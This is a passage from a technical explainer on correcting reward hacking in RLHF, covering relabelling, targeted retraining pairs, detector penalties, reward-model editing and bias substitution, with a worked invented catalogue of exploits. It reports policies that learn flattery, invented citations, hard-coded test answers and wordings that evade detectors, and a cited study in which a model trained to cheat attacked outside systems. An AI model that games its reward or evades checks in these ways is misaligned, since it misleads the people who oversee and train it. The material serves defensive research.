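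Ordinary overoptimization can reveal shared faults, because it needs only one reward model. But it supplies far fewer bad answers. On the test prompts in the synthetic setting, it produced a successful attack 7.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the adversarial policy. A developer should therefore check that each answer from an overoptimized policy is worse than its partner before labelling it as rejected.

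Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to find its own errors. Its scores guide a language model during generation towards answers that the reward model misjudges, including good answers that score too low as well as bad answers that score too high. A list of exploits contains only overrated answers, so including underrated ones in the retraining data could reduce the risk of overcorrection.

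Pathmanathan and Huang trained reward models further on a small number of reward-model failures. They measured robustness by how much a reward model's win rate dropped when they altered the answers in four ways. Across two public datasets and models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, robustness improved by an average of 35% to 45%, with no loss of quality on familiar data.

They also used the retrained models to train policies and to select the best of several answers. Answer quality did not decline, and the models relied less on irrelevant features. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the models would remain sound through a much longer training run.

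### Would any extra data have helped?

A reward model may improve after retraining because of the particular exploits in the new pairs or simply because it has seen more data. He and colleagues ran a control to separate these explanations. They used their tool for explaining reward models to identify features that didn't seem related to quality. For one reward model, they found six, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

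They had GPT-4o add these features to rejected answers, then checked that the preferred answers were still better. They trained one copy of each reward model on the new pairs and another on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
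| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without this control, a reader could easily have credited the whole improvement to the targeted pairs. Targeting made a larger difference on a second test of bias, where ordinary data produced about a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for Mistral. The Skywork model, which began with the highest scores on both tests, gained little from either kind of data.

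The flattery results show that not just any extra data will help. Adding ordinary data lowered accuracy on the flattery part of RewardHackBench for all three reward models, by 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Adding targeted pairs raised it for two of the models and lowered it for the third. General ability changed by less than two points in either direction. He et al. report only benchmark results for the retrained models, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit them less.

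Retraining can also leave most of a strong bias in place. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) compared two retraining methods on five reward models, using a test built from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. The original models chose the preferred answer only 32.8% of the time on average. One method raised this to 37.6%, and the other, which used pairs made by changing specific features, to 37.0%. Both results are well below the 50% expected from guessing, and both methods made one of the five models slightly worse.

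Liu and colleagues reached 50.8% without retraining, by editing the reward model's output-layer weights to reduce its dependence on features such as length and confidence. They developed the editing method themselves, so someone else might get better results from the retraining methods. They trained policies against the original and edited versions of one reward model but not against the retrained ones, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, an edit takes little enough effort to try before collecting thousands of pairs.

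A developer can also keep the preference data and change how the reward model learns from it. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) add a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the scores in each batch toward zero, which discourages extreme scores. In policy training with 8-billion-parameter reward models, this cut answer length by 40% and raised the policy's win rate by 7%. The method doesn't require a description of the exploit, so it is useful when the developer knows that the scores are unreliable but not why.

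### What several rounds achieve

A developer can repeat the whole process, collecting new judgements each time a policy finds new weaknesses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The team trained a new, much smaller reward model, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

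Unlike the pairs that Baldo and colleagues made, these were each judged afresh by the gold model, so an answer with a suspicious feature could still win if it was better overall. This protects against the overcorrection that comes from always putting the feature in the losing answer.

Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and gold scores rose. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round, whatever choices the team made.

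Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from every round. This fits the idea that a reward model needs to be trained on old exploits again to keep giving them low scores. The cost of training the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but for a few rounds it is probably a small part of the total cost.

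The starting policy also matters. Restarting from the original reference policy each round was most robust, although it gives up the progress from earlier rounds. Policies that continued from a previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even though the reward model had improved. A developer who has just fixed an exploit should therefore not resume training the policy that learned it.

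Wolf and colleagues used a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million, so their figure of three rounds may not hold for larger systems. They also used a gold model, which excludes rater flaws from the experiment. With human raters, each additional round trains the reward model further on the raters' mistakes as well as their sound preferences. If the reward model still gives an exploit extra reward after a round in which raters judged many examples of it, the developer should go back to the original verdict and check whether the raters were choosing the exploit all along.

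## When does a penalty work, and when does it move the problem?

Relabelling and retraining both change what the reward model has learned. A targeted penalty leaves the reward model as it is and takes points off during policy training whenever an answer shows the exploit:

training reward = s(x, y) − w · h(x, y)

Here s is the reward model's score, h is 1 if a detector finds the exploit in the answer and 0 otherwise, and w is the penalty's weight. The detector can be a few lines of code or a language model given a description of the exploit. For a feature that comes in degrees, such as length, h can be a quantity. The developer normally keeps the KL penalty as well.

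A penalty acts on the policy's answers, so it can counter an exploit whether the reward model or its raters are at fault. This makes it useful when tests to locate the fault were inconclusive. If the raters are at fault, though, the penalty needs a detector that can catch what they missed or mistook for a virtue.

### What to penalize, and how heavily

A penalty suits an exploit that a detector can recognize in a single answer and that people rarely want. Redundant spacing meets both conditions, since a short program can find it and nobody asks for it. Lists are just as easy to detect, but many questions call for one. Nobody wants an invented citation, but detecting one requires looking up every reference. Flattery is difficult in both respects, because agreement is appropriate when the user is correct, and the detector would have to check whether that is the case.

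The penalty's weight must at least cancel the exploit's reward bonus. The needless apology from the sample catalogue entry earns 0.9 points and has a base rate of 2%. With β at 0.1 and no penalty, the optimal policy apologizes in 99% of its answers. A weight of 0.5 leaves a bonus of 0.4 points, and the policy still apologizes in 53% of answers. A weight of 0.9 brings the rate back to 2%. A weight of 1.2 lowers it to 0.1%, but if the detector also flags needed apologies, the policy will stop apologizing for real mistakes too.

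A single penalty weight may not suit every prompt. Wang and colleagues found a large bonus for lists in how-to guides and almost none on a broad mix of prompts, so a penalty heavy enough for the guides would nearly eliminate lists everywhere else.

Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose one flags a share t of the answers that have the exploit and a share f of those that don't. If its errors are random, the penalty weight must be b / (t − f) to cancel the bonus b. If the bonus is 0.9, a detector that finds 90% of apologies and raises no false alarms needs a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9. Consistent errors are much worse. If the detector always misses the same 10% of wordings, such as apologies without the word "sorry", those wordings keep the whole bonus. The best possible policy then apologizes in 94% of its answers, nearly always in words that the detector misses, and raising the weight hardly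 changes this.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, let the weight adjust itself during training. They set a ceiling for the exploit and repeatedly update the weight:

w ← max(0, w + a · (current level − ceiling))

where a controls the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the exploit is above the ceiling and relaxes once it is below. With an ordinary detector, the exploit's base rate would be a natural ceiling, because the reference policy presumably also uses the feature where it belongs.

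Beigi and colleagues' own, more elaborate detector compares a policy's answers from before and after training to reconstruct the reward that shaped it, splits that reward into features, and picks out those that contribute unusually much to the scores of 100 to 500 known exploits. In a test on long-winded answers, 42% of the unpenalized policy's answers were both longer and worse than the alternatives. A plain length penalty lowered this to 32%, a fixed penalty on the selected features to 16%, and a self-adjusting penalty to 15%. The self-adjusting penalty did little better than a well-chosen fixed weight, but it removed the need to choose that weight.

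### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues ran the fullest test of penalties, using a language model to write them while the policy trained. Every five steps, the model reads 32 answers from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each beat the average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits among the higher-scoring answers, because training already discourages the lower-scoring ones, and describes each habit precisely enough for a judge to recognize it in a single reply.

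A habit can get a new penalty only if it appears in answers to at least two prompts and passes a further check that no existing penalty covers it. At most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller language model then checks all 512 answers in every step against the whole list, and each penalty that applies lowers the answer's score by half a point. A penalty drops off the list if no answer in a step triggers it.

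The table compares this method with training on the reward model alone. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the writing benchmark.

| Training reward | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, average of steps 150–200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, average of steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

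The penalty worked better than early stopping, the simplest remedy for overoptimization. Even late in training, the penalized policies scored higher than the unpenalized ones had at their best. The penalized policies did decline a little, but less than the unpenalized ones. Between their best checkpoints and step 200, the penalized counselling policy lost 0.12 points and the unpenalized one lost 0.32. For writing, the losses were 1.6 and 4.1.

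About half of the counselling gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, how natural and unformulaic the replies were. The penalized policy led by 1.14 points on that criterion late in training, and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four, which include clinical accuracy. In one exchange from the paper, a client says that praying is all they can do. The unpenalized policy lists the client's worries back to them, calls prayer their way of taking care of themselves, and asks whether they would like to talk about something else or keep going. The penalized policy says it is glad they have prayer and asks what they pray for when they think of their grandfather.

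The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, so its grades could have favoured the penalized policy. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models grade the same counselling conversations, and the gaps were 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 originally. The counselling comparison still includes only one run with penalties and one without.

The penalties reduced the habits without eliminating them. At the end of training, replies showed an average of more than four of the 20 listed habits without the penalties and fewer than two with them. The half-point penalty may not have cancelled the bonus for every habit, and nobody measured those bonuses. The penalized policy ended 0.08 points behind the unpenalized one in counselling and 1.26 points behind in writing, so the two reward models probably use different scales, and half a point may have been a much heavier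 penalty in one task than in the other.

The method can only penalize a habit that has already appeared. The habit of opening with "Okay" spread the same way it did without penalties until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it. A penalty can also come too late, because it has no effect once all 16 answers to a prompt have the habit and lose the same half point.

Rare exploits may never reach the list. Over 200 steps, the language model reads about 1,300 of the policy's 102,400 answers. An exploit that appears in 0.5% of answers has about a 36% chance of appearing at least twice in at least one of the 40 samples. Flattery of risky plans, which ranked first in the invented catalogue, was about that rare. A developer who has already overoptimized a policy against the same reward model can avoid some of this delay by penalizing the catalogued exploits from the first step.

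Judging every answer also takes computing power. Baldo and colleagues limit how much by using a small judge that checks the whole list in one pass, and by writing new penalties in the background while training continues. They point out that this still takes less computing power than retraining the reward model and restarting the policy's training.

### Removing a feature inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues avoid the judge by changing how the reward model computes its score. Just before the output layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers average z over answers that have a feature, such as wordiness, and subtract the average over answers that lack it. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction v, and they replace z with

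z − α(v · z)v

where v · z measures how strongly the answer shows the feature and α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the edit removes everything along that direction.

If the output layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers, as it usually does, the edit amounts to a penalty. The detector is v · z, and the penalty's weight depends on how much the reward model relied on the direction v. When the reward model wrongly lowers the score for a feature, the same edit raises it again.

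This treatment worked on length, hedging and the order of answer options in at least some reward models. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on an outside test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one newer model, which had scored long answers too low, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The largest drop in average accuracy on that test was from 70.1% to 69.3%. When Fein and colleagues used the edited models to pick the best of 64 answers, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. A win rate that adjusts for length also improved for four of the five models.

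Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the reward for sycophancy, or agreeing with users who were wrong, without also reducing it for agreeing with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement along much the same direction. A penalty from an outside judge would have the same problem unless the judge knew the correct answer. The team also classes a weak bias for or against the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to correction.

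Removing too much can discard useful information. One experiment measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred for an answer and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Fully removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in a second and from 0.27 to 0.10 in a third. Removal at half strength left the second model at 0.35 and raised the third to 0.33. Trying several strengths is therefore worthwhile.

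### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

A penalty can reduce the behavior it targets and still make answers worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a strong public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Heaviest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
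| Average confidence that the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have seen shorter answers and no drawback. Training without the length penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was probably the cause.

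The paper calls it bias substitution when a fix for one exploit pushes the policy onto another. In its account, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already give higher scores to answers that sound sure. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" then lowers the score twice, by adding tokens and by sounding unsure.

The experiment doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only four points out of a hundred while accuracy fell by fifteen, and a more confident tone doesn't by itself cause a policy to lose knowledge. Shorter answers may leave less room to work towards the right one. The penalty was also heavy. Cutting 34 tokens gained an answer 2.7 reward points, enough under the Bradley-Terry model to turn an even split into a 94% preference. A milder penalty, or one on padding alone, might have done less harm.

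Under the formula for the best possible policy, cancelling the bonus for one feature leaves any independent feature exactly as common as before. The paper describes the penalty as redirecting optimization pressure, which can wrongly suggest that a fixed amount of pressure has to go somewhere. One feature replaces another only if the two are linked. They may compete for the same place in an answer, like two stock openings, or they may tend to occur together or apart in the reference policy's answers, as length and hedging probably do. The training recipe can also link them. If a developer stops each run at a set KL divergence, removing one exploit leaves more room for the rest.

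### Five outcomes of a fix

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a fix by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. It compares the true quality of their answers and any unwanted features the fix did not target.

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
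| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

The definitions count any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, so "contaminated" can describe a welcome side effect. For all five, the paper warns that the same correction can lead to a different outcome when fitted to different data, for example when people labelled one set and a language model labelled the other.

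Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that no score from such a test can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. The proof compares four situations that have the same test answers, reward model and correction, and differ only in the reference policy. Any score is therefore the same in all four, yet training leads to a different outcome in each.

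In a version of the paper's example, a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and true quality, and a fix removes the reward for length. Assume that β is 1 and that, in the reference policy's answers, the features are normally distributed and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. The fix then lowers the policy's average confidence, in standard deviations, by the correlation between length and confidence, and its average quality by the correlation between length and quality. If either correlation is negative, the corresponding average rises instead.

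| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference policy's long answers tend to be better and more hedged. Rewarding length therefore also raised quality and restrained confidence, and the fix removed both effects.

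The proof assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as they do in standard tests of reward models. If they come from the reference policy, a developer who knows β can estimate what training would do by weighting each answer by e^(s/β). The estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy almost never produces, and exploits are often among these answers.

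Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. If a correction halves all of a reward model's score differences, the model's ranking accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. The exploit may then become rarer only because the policy has learned less overall.

Measuring the trained policies does distinguish the outcomes, as the paper's second theorem states formally. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to the quality and features of those policies' answers. Measuring true quality and deciding which features to track remain difficult in practice.

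### What the published fixes leave untested

The paper surveys 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reports enough to show that it removed a bias rather than moving it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the survey's own retests. Twelve others trained or selected with the corrected reward and found better answers, but didn't report changes across a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's true quality.

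This is a demanding standard, and failing to meet it isn't evidence that a method moved a bias. But the survey found a more specific gap in that none of the works measured the resulting policy's confidence, even though many of the methods reduce a preference for length.

A repeat test of one published method shows that a penalty can do well on a fixed test and still introduce a new bias. The method fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Over five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of many answers lowered quality on one benchmark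 for two of the five models and raised it for two. It also lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3.6 points for one model.

### Checking a fix on a policy

The same check works for a penalty, an edited reward model, relabelled data or a retrained reward model.

1. Train a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or draw many answers from the reference policy and keep the best. Do the same with the original reward.
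2. Measure true quality in both sets of answers with something independent of the reward, such as expert judgement or questions with known answers.
3. Measure the targeted exploit and a list of features that the fix did not target. The paper recommends at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and the rest of the exploit catalogue is an obvious addition.
4. Compare the spread of the scores before and after the fix, and adjust β if it has changed.
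5. Repeat the check from a second reference policy with a different origin.

Picking the best of many answers takes less compute than training, but it can't show what a long training run would do. If a feature appears in one answer in a thousand, it can appear in at most about 6% of best-of-64 picks, however large its reward bonus. A short training run is a better check for exploits that start out rare.

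The check needs about 1,100 answers from each policy to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%, which is more than a casual reading would cover. A developer who tests 20 features at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm. *Reward Bias Substitution* accepts the extra false alarms to miss fewer substitutions. A second sample can then test the features that seemed to change.

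If quality falls, the developer can apply the fix at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If any of these settings produces better answers than the original reward, the full fix was too strong. If every setting makes the answers worse, the penalized feature was probably tied to something people wanted, and the developer needs to penalize something narrower, such as repetition instead of length.

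Even if the measured features show no substitution, the policy may have moved to something nobody measured, so the paper suggests claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel".

### Does a growing list answer substitution or chase it?

Baldo and colleagues' method responds to substitution more directly than a fixed list of checks can, because it looks for new habits in the policy's own answers without anyone having to name them beforehand. When the policy moves from one exploit to another, the method can penalize the new one within a few steps. The penalized policies also ended with better answers on the benchmarks, which rules out the worst outcome, at least as far as the benchmarks measure quality. Penalties kept the counselling score high in conversations of several turns and when the team trained against its retrained reward model.

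If the policy were running out of exploits, new penalties should have become rarer during training. The counts below come from the paper's record of when each penalty was added, and they include one writing penalty that was brought back with new wording.

| Training steps | New counselling penalties | New writing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 7 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 2 |

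The writing list grew more slowly over time, but the counselling list grew as fast in the last 50 steps as in the first 50. Many of the later counselling entries are close variants of earlier ones. For example, entries from steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 all penalize unrequested explanations of psychology or of why a technique works, in slightly different words.

This repetition has two possible explanations. The policy may have kept finding versions of the habit that the judge didn't recognize from the existing descriptions, as in the example of apologies without "sorry", in which case each penalty moved the problem. Or half a point may have been too little to cancel the bonus, so the habit persisted and the language model described it again. In that case, the overlapping penalties helped by accident, since a reply that triggers all five loses 2.5 points. Measuring the habit's reward bonus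 and how often the descriptions matched the same replies would distinguish the two explanations.

The list could also cause the kind of substitution that the length penalty did. More than half of the 20 counselling items penalize added length, and two penalize hedging, such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark". Together they push the policy towards short, unqualified replies. The higher score for clinical accuracy is some evidence against serious harm, but Baldo and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy became overconfident. Their result could be either a success or a contaminated success under the classification in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

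On this evidence, a policy does replace penalized habits with new ones as the list of penalties grows, but adding to the list can still be worthwhile if developers add new penalties before the new habits spread. The list works best on habits that a language model can detect by reading a few dozen answers. If the policy switches from padding to confident errors, the change is much harder for the model to detect, so a developer who uses such a list should also track accuracy on questions with known answers and a fixed set of features that the list doesn't target.

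## When is it right to leave an exploit alone, and how do the choices fit together?

Relabelling, retraining and penalties all take resources, and each has made some answers worse in published experiments. A developer with a long catalogue of exploits will therefore leave some of them alone. Four reasons can justify this, but the developer has to test whether each one holds instead of assuming it does.

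### Grounds for acceptance

One reason to leave an exploit alone is that people may, on reflection, want the feature the reward model favours. Lambert argues that style is a lasting source of value to people and is intertwined with the information it presents, so a reward model that favours a clear layout may be right. Votes alone don't establish this. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where long, emoji-filled, enthusiastic answers took it to second place. The version Meta released landed far down the leaderboard. Visitors chose the experimental version's style in quick comparisons, which doesn't show that they would want it every day. Leaving an exploit alone for this reason is justified only if people's considered judgement favours the feature and the reward bonus is no larger than that judgement supports.

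It may be reasonable to leave an exploit alone if an ordinary training run is unlikely to reach it, but a low base rate is not enough to show that. Deng and colleagues looked at programs that passed only the example tests in one coding environment. Among these programs, incorrect implementations were relatively common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated training. The decision to accept an exploit should therefore depend on how common it is predicted to be under the planned training recipe.

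It may be right to leave an exploit alone when its harm is slight and does not add up. The goblin habit seemed to meet this test when OpenAI first measured it, so the developer should judge many answers together and check whether they will be used to train the next model. Exploits that amount to cheating need more caution. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems to get a better score. In the reward-auditing experiments of Beigi and colleagues, training a model only to game coding tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Neither result suggests that a stock phrase would lead to other misbehavior.

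Finally, every available fix may do more harm than the exploit. For example, the heavy length penalty made answers to factual questions less accurate. In the invented catalogue, the stock opening adds about 51 units of harm per 1,000 answers. A fix that made one reader in a hundred ask again, at 10 units of harm each, would add 100 units per 1,000 answers. The developer should try a weaker or narrower fix before leaving an exploit alone for this reason.

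### What an acceptance should record

An accepted exploit needs a written reason, a prevalence threshold that reopens the case, and someone responsible for monitoring it during training. The reason should be specific enough for a second person to check. For example, a claim that the exploit is "too rare to matter" should come with the base rate, the number of answers sampled, the reward bonus and the planned β.

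Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to act. If an exploit's odds double every ten steps, it takes 66 steps to go from 1% of answers to half of them, but only 32 steps from 10%. A 10% threshold is therefore too late if writing and testing a penalty takes as long as 40 training steps. With 512 answers per step, 1% is only about five answers, so an average over ten steps gives a steadier reading.

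Monitoring works for exploits such as spacing or stock phrases, which a program can count. It is a poor reason to leave convincing errors unfixed, because the monitor may miss them too.

### A limit on the whole run

An accepted exploit still earns extra reward. A larger β or an earlier stop limits both accepted exploits and those nobody has found yet. Doubling β would change the invented catalogue as follows:

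| Exploit | Added harm per 1,000 answers, β = 0.1 | Added harm per 1,000 answers, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery of risky plans | 930 | 280 |
| Invented citations | 790 | 170 |
| Lists where prose would be clearer | 220 | 100 |
| Stock opening | 51 | 11 |
| Redundant spacing | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Total | about 2,000 | about 560 |

The limit also holds back real improvement. Suppose people want answers to begin with the main point, and the reward model correctly adds 0.3 points when they do. If 10% of the reference policy's answers begin this way, training raises the share to 69% when β is 0.1 but only to 33% when β is 0.2. Doubling β removes 72% of the added harm and 61% of this improvement.

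Beigi and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter model allow a similar comparison with real data. The table shows how much of each exploit's rise their KL penalty prevented, and how much of the gain in quality it also prevented.

| Task | Rise in the exploit prevented | Gain in quality lost | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers under disagreement | 41% | 26% | Helpfulness score |
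| Long answers | 40% | 46% | Overlap with reference summaries |
| Gaming coding tests | 25% | 42% | Success on held-out tests |

The penalty was a reasonable bargain only on the first task. These figures come from one model, and another β might have done better.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty can be relied on. They treat the reward as true value plus an error. If the error is independent of true value and very large errors are vanishingly rare, as in a normal distribution, weakening the penalty lets true value rise without limit. But if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the reference policy and writing no better answers.

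For example, suppose one answer in a million gets a score that is 1,000 points too high. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4 points.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about extreme scores, but the researchers think real errors are probably not independent of true value. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured also suggest this, since independent,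 light-tailed errors would not make the best possible policy worse. Kwa and colleagues also show that when true value has a light tail, a cap on KL divergence limits the average true value a policy can reach.

Stopping early also gives up some performance. Even Baldo and colleagues' best unpenalized checkpoints scored below their penalized policies. With a good detector of reward hacking, however, stopping early may give up less performance than applying a penalty throughout training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used such a detector to decide when to stop, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with a KL penalty.

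*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage without repairing the reward. It also notes that some recent large runs use no KL penalty. The runs it cites trained models to reason, one of them with rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence that a run against a learned reward model can do without a limit.

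### From verdict to first choice

The verdict on where the fault lies usually determines the lasting fix, and the exploit's rank determines how soon the developer needs it.

| What the tests found | First choice | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Rater flaw | Relabel under better conditions, then retrain | If the preference data hardly contain the feature, collect new judgements of the trained policy's answers |
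| Reward model error, including confounded data | Retrain with targeted pairs | If a program can recognize the feature and nobody wants it, a permanent penalty is cheaper |
| Both faults | Relabel, then retrain on the corrected labels and targeted pairs | If one fault explains nearly all of the gap, treat only that one |
| An urgent exploit that a detector can recognize | Add a penalty while making the slower fix | If no detector is reliable, raise β or stop earlier |
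| A feature people want, with a suitable bonus | Accept it and remove the entry | If it becomes tiresome when most answers have it, keep the entry |
| A real fault with a low rank | Accept it, with a threshold | If the policy's answers will train the next model, fix it now |

Differences in taste don't fit any row, because none of the fixes decides whom to serve.

### When the verdict is uncertain

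Small samples and disagreement among judges can leave the verdict open. The developer can then compare what each wrong choice would cost.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether the reward model or the raters are at fault, and needs labels for 600 new pairs. Ordinary raters would charge $1,000 and specialists $9,000. Retraining and checking the result costs another $12,000, whichever group does the labeling. Specialists' labels work in either case, because the two groups agree when only the reward model is at fault. If the raters are at fault, ordinary raters' labels fail and the developer has to pay for a second round with specialists.

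Starting with specialists therefore costs $21,000. Starting with ordinary raters costs $13,000, plus $21,000 if the raters turn out to be at fault. Starting with specialists is cheaper on average when the chance that the raters are at fault exceeds 8/21, or about 38%. At even odds, a test that established whether the raters were at fault would be worth up to $4,000. These figures exclude the harm an exploit does during a wasted round, which is another reason to start with specialists when the exploit is serious.

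When developers are unsure whether people want the feature, they should ask how soon each mistake would come to light. Users would soon complain about needless apologies if the developer wrongly accepted them, but they might not complain about invented citations. Unnecessary fixes cause problems too. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments with automatic scoring. The team had to repair 23 environments where safeguards blocked honest work or the grader hid results.

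### The five exploits, from verdict to check

In the invented catalogue, the developer tests each exploit by collecting 400 judgements from raters and 400 from better-equipped judges. The percentages show how often each group prefers the version with the exploit.

| Rank and exploit | Reward model's probability | Raters | Considered judgement | First verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flattery of risky plans | 57% | 58% | 24% | Rater flaw |
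| 2. Invented citations | 57% | 12% | 9% | Reward model error |
| 3. Lists where prose would be clearer | 55% | 42% | 41% | Reward model error from confounded data |
| 4. Stock opening | 60% | 49% | 48% | Reward model error |
| 5. Redundant spacing | 73% | 2% | 2% | Reward model error |

Flattery and invented citations are urgent, so the developer protects any model released before the lasting fixes are ready. Flattery has no reliable detector, so the developer raises β to 0.2. For citations, a program looks up each reference. It catches 80% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 5% of other answers, so the developer sets the penalty for a flagged answer at 0.3 / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.4 points. Even if the program always misses the same fifth of invented citations, their predicted prevalence falls from 4.3% to 1.4%.

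The developer then hires independent advisers to relabel replies about risky plans, and collects new pairs for citations and lists. In some of the list pairs, the preferred reply contains a useful list. The developer retrains once, using all of this data.

The bonuses for flattery and lists dropped below zero, but the bonus for invented citations only fell from 0.30 to 0.28. The raters in the test had to justify each choice in writing, so most looked up the references. The new pairs went through the ordinary labelling job, where raters worked quickly and preferred the answer with the invented citation 57% of the time. That rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.28, so the retrained model had learned its raters' preference almost exactly. The original verdict was wrong because the test had changed the raters' working conditions.

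The developer changes the verdict to a rater flaw, pays judges to look up every reference, and retrains on their labels. The table gives the final results, with β back at 0.1 and the temporary penalty removed. A negative figure means the exploit is rarer after training than in the reference policy.

| Exploit | Action | Final bonus | Predicted prevalence | Added harm per 1,000 answers | Later check |
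|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of risky plans | Relabelling | −0.10 | 1.9% | 930 → −62 | Advisers also confirm that replies still encourage sound plans |
| Invented citations | Retraining, then relabelling | −0.20 | 0.1% | 790 → 660 → −43 | Someone looks up every reference in 500 answers |
| Lists where prose would be clearer | Retraining | −0.05 | 13% | 220 → −34 | How-to guides still use numbered steps |
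| Stock opening | Permanent penalty of 0.4 | 0 after the penalty | 2% | 51 → 0 | No other opening exceeds 10% of answers |
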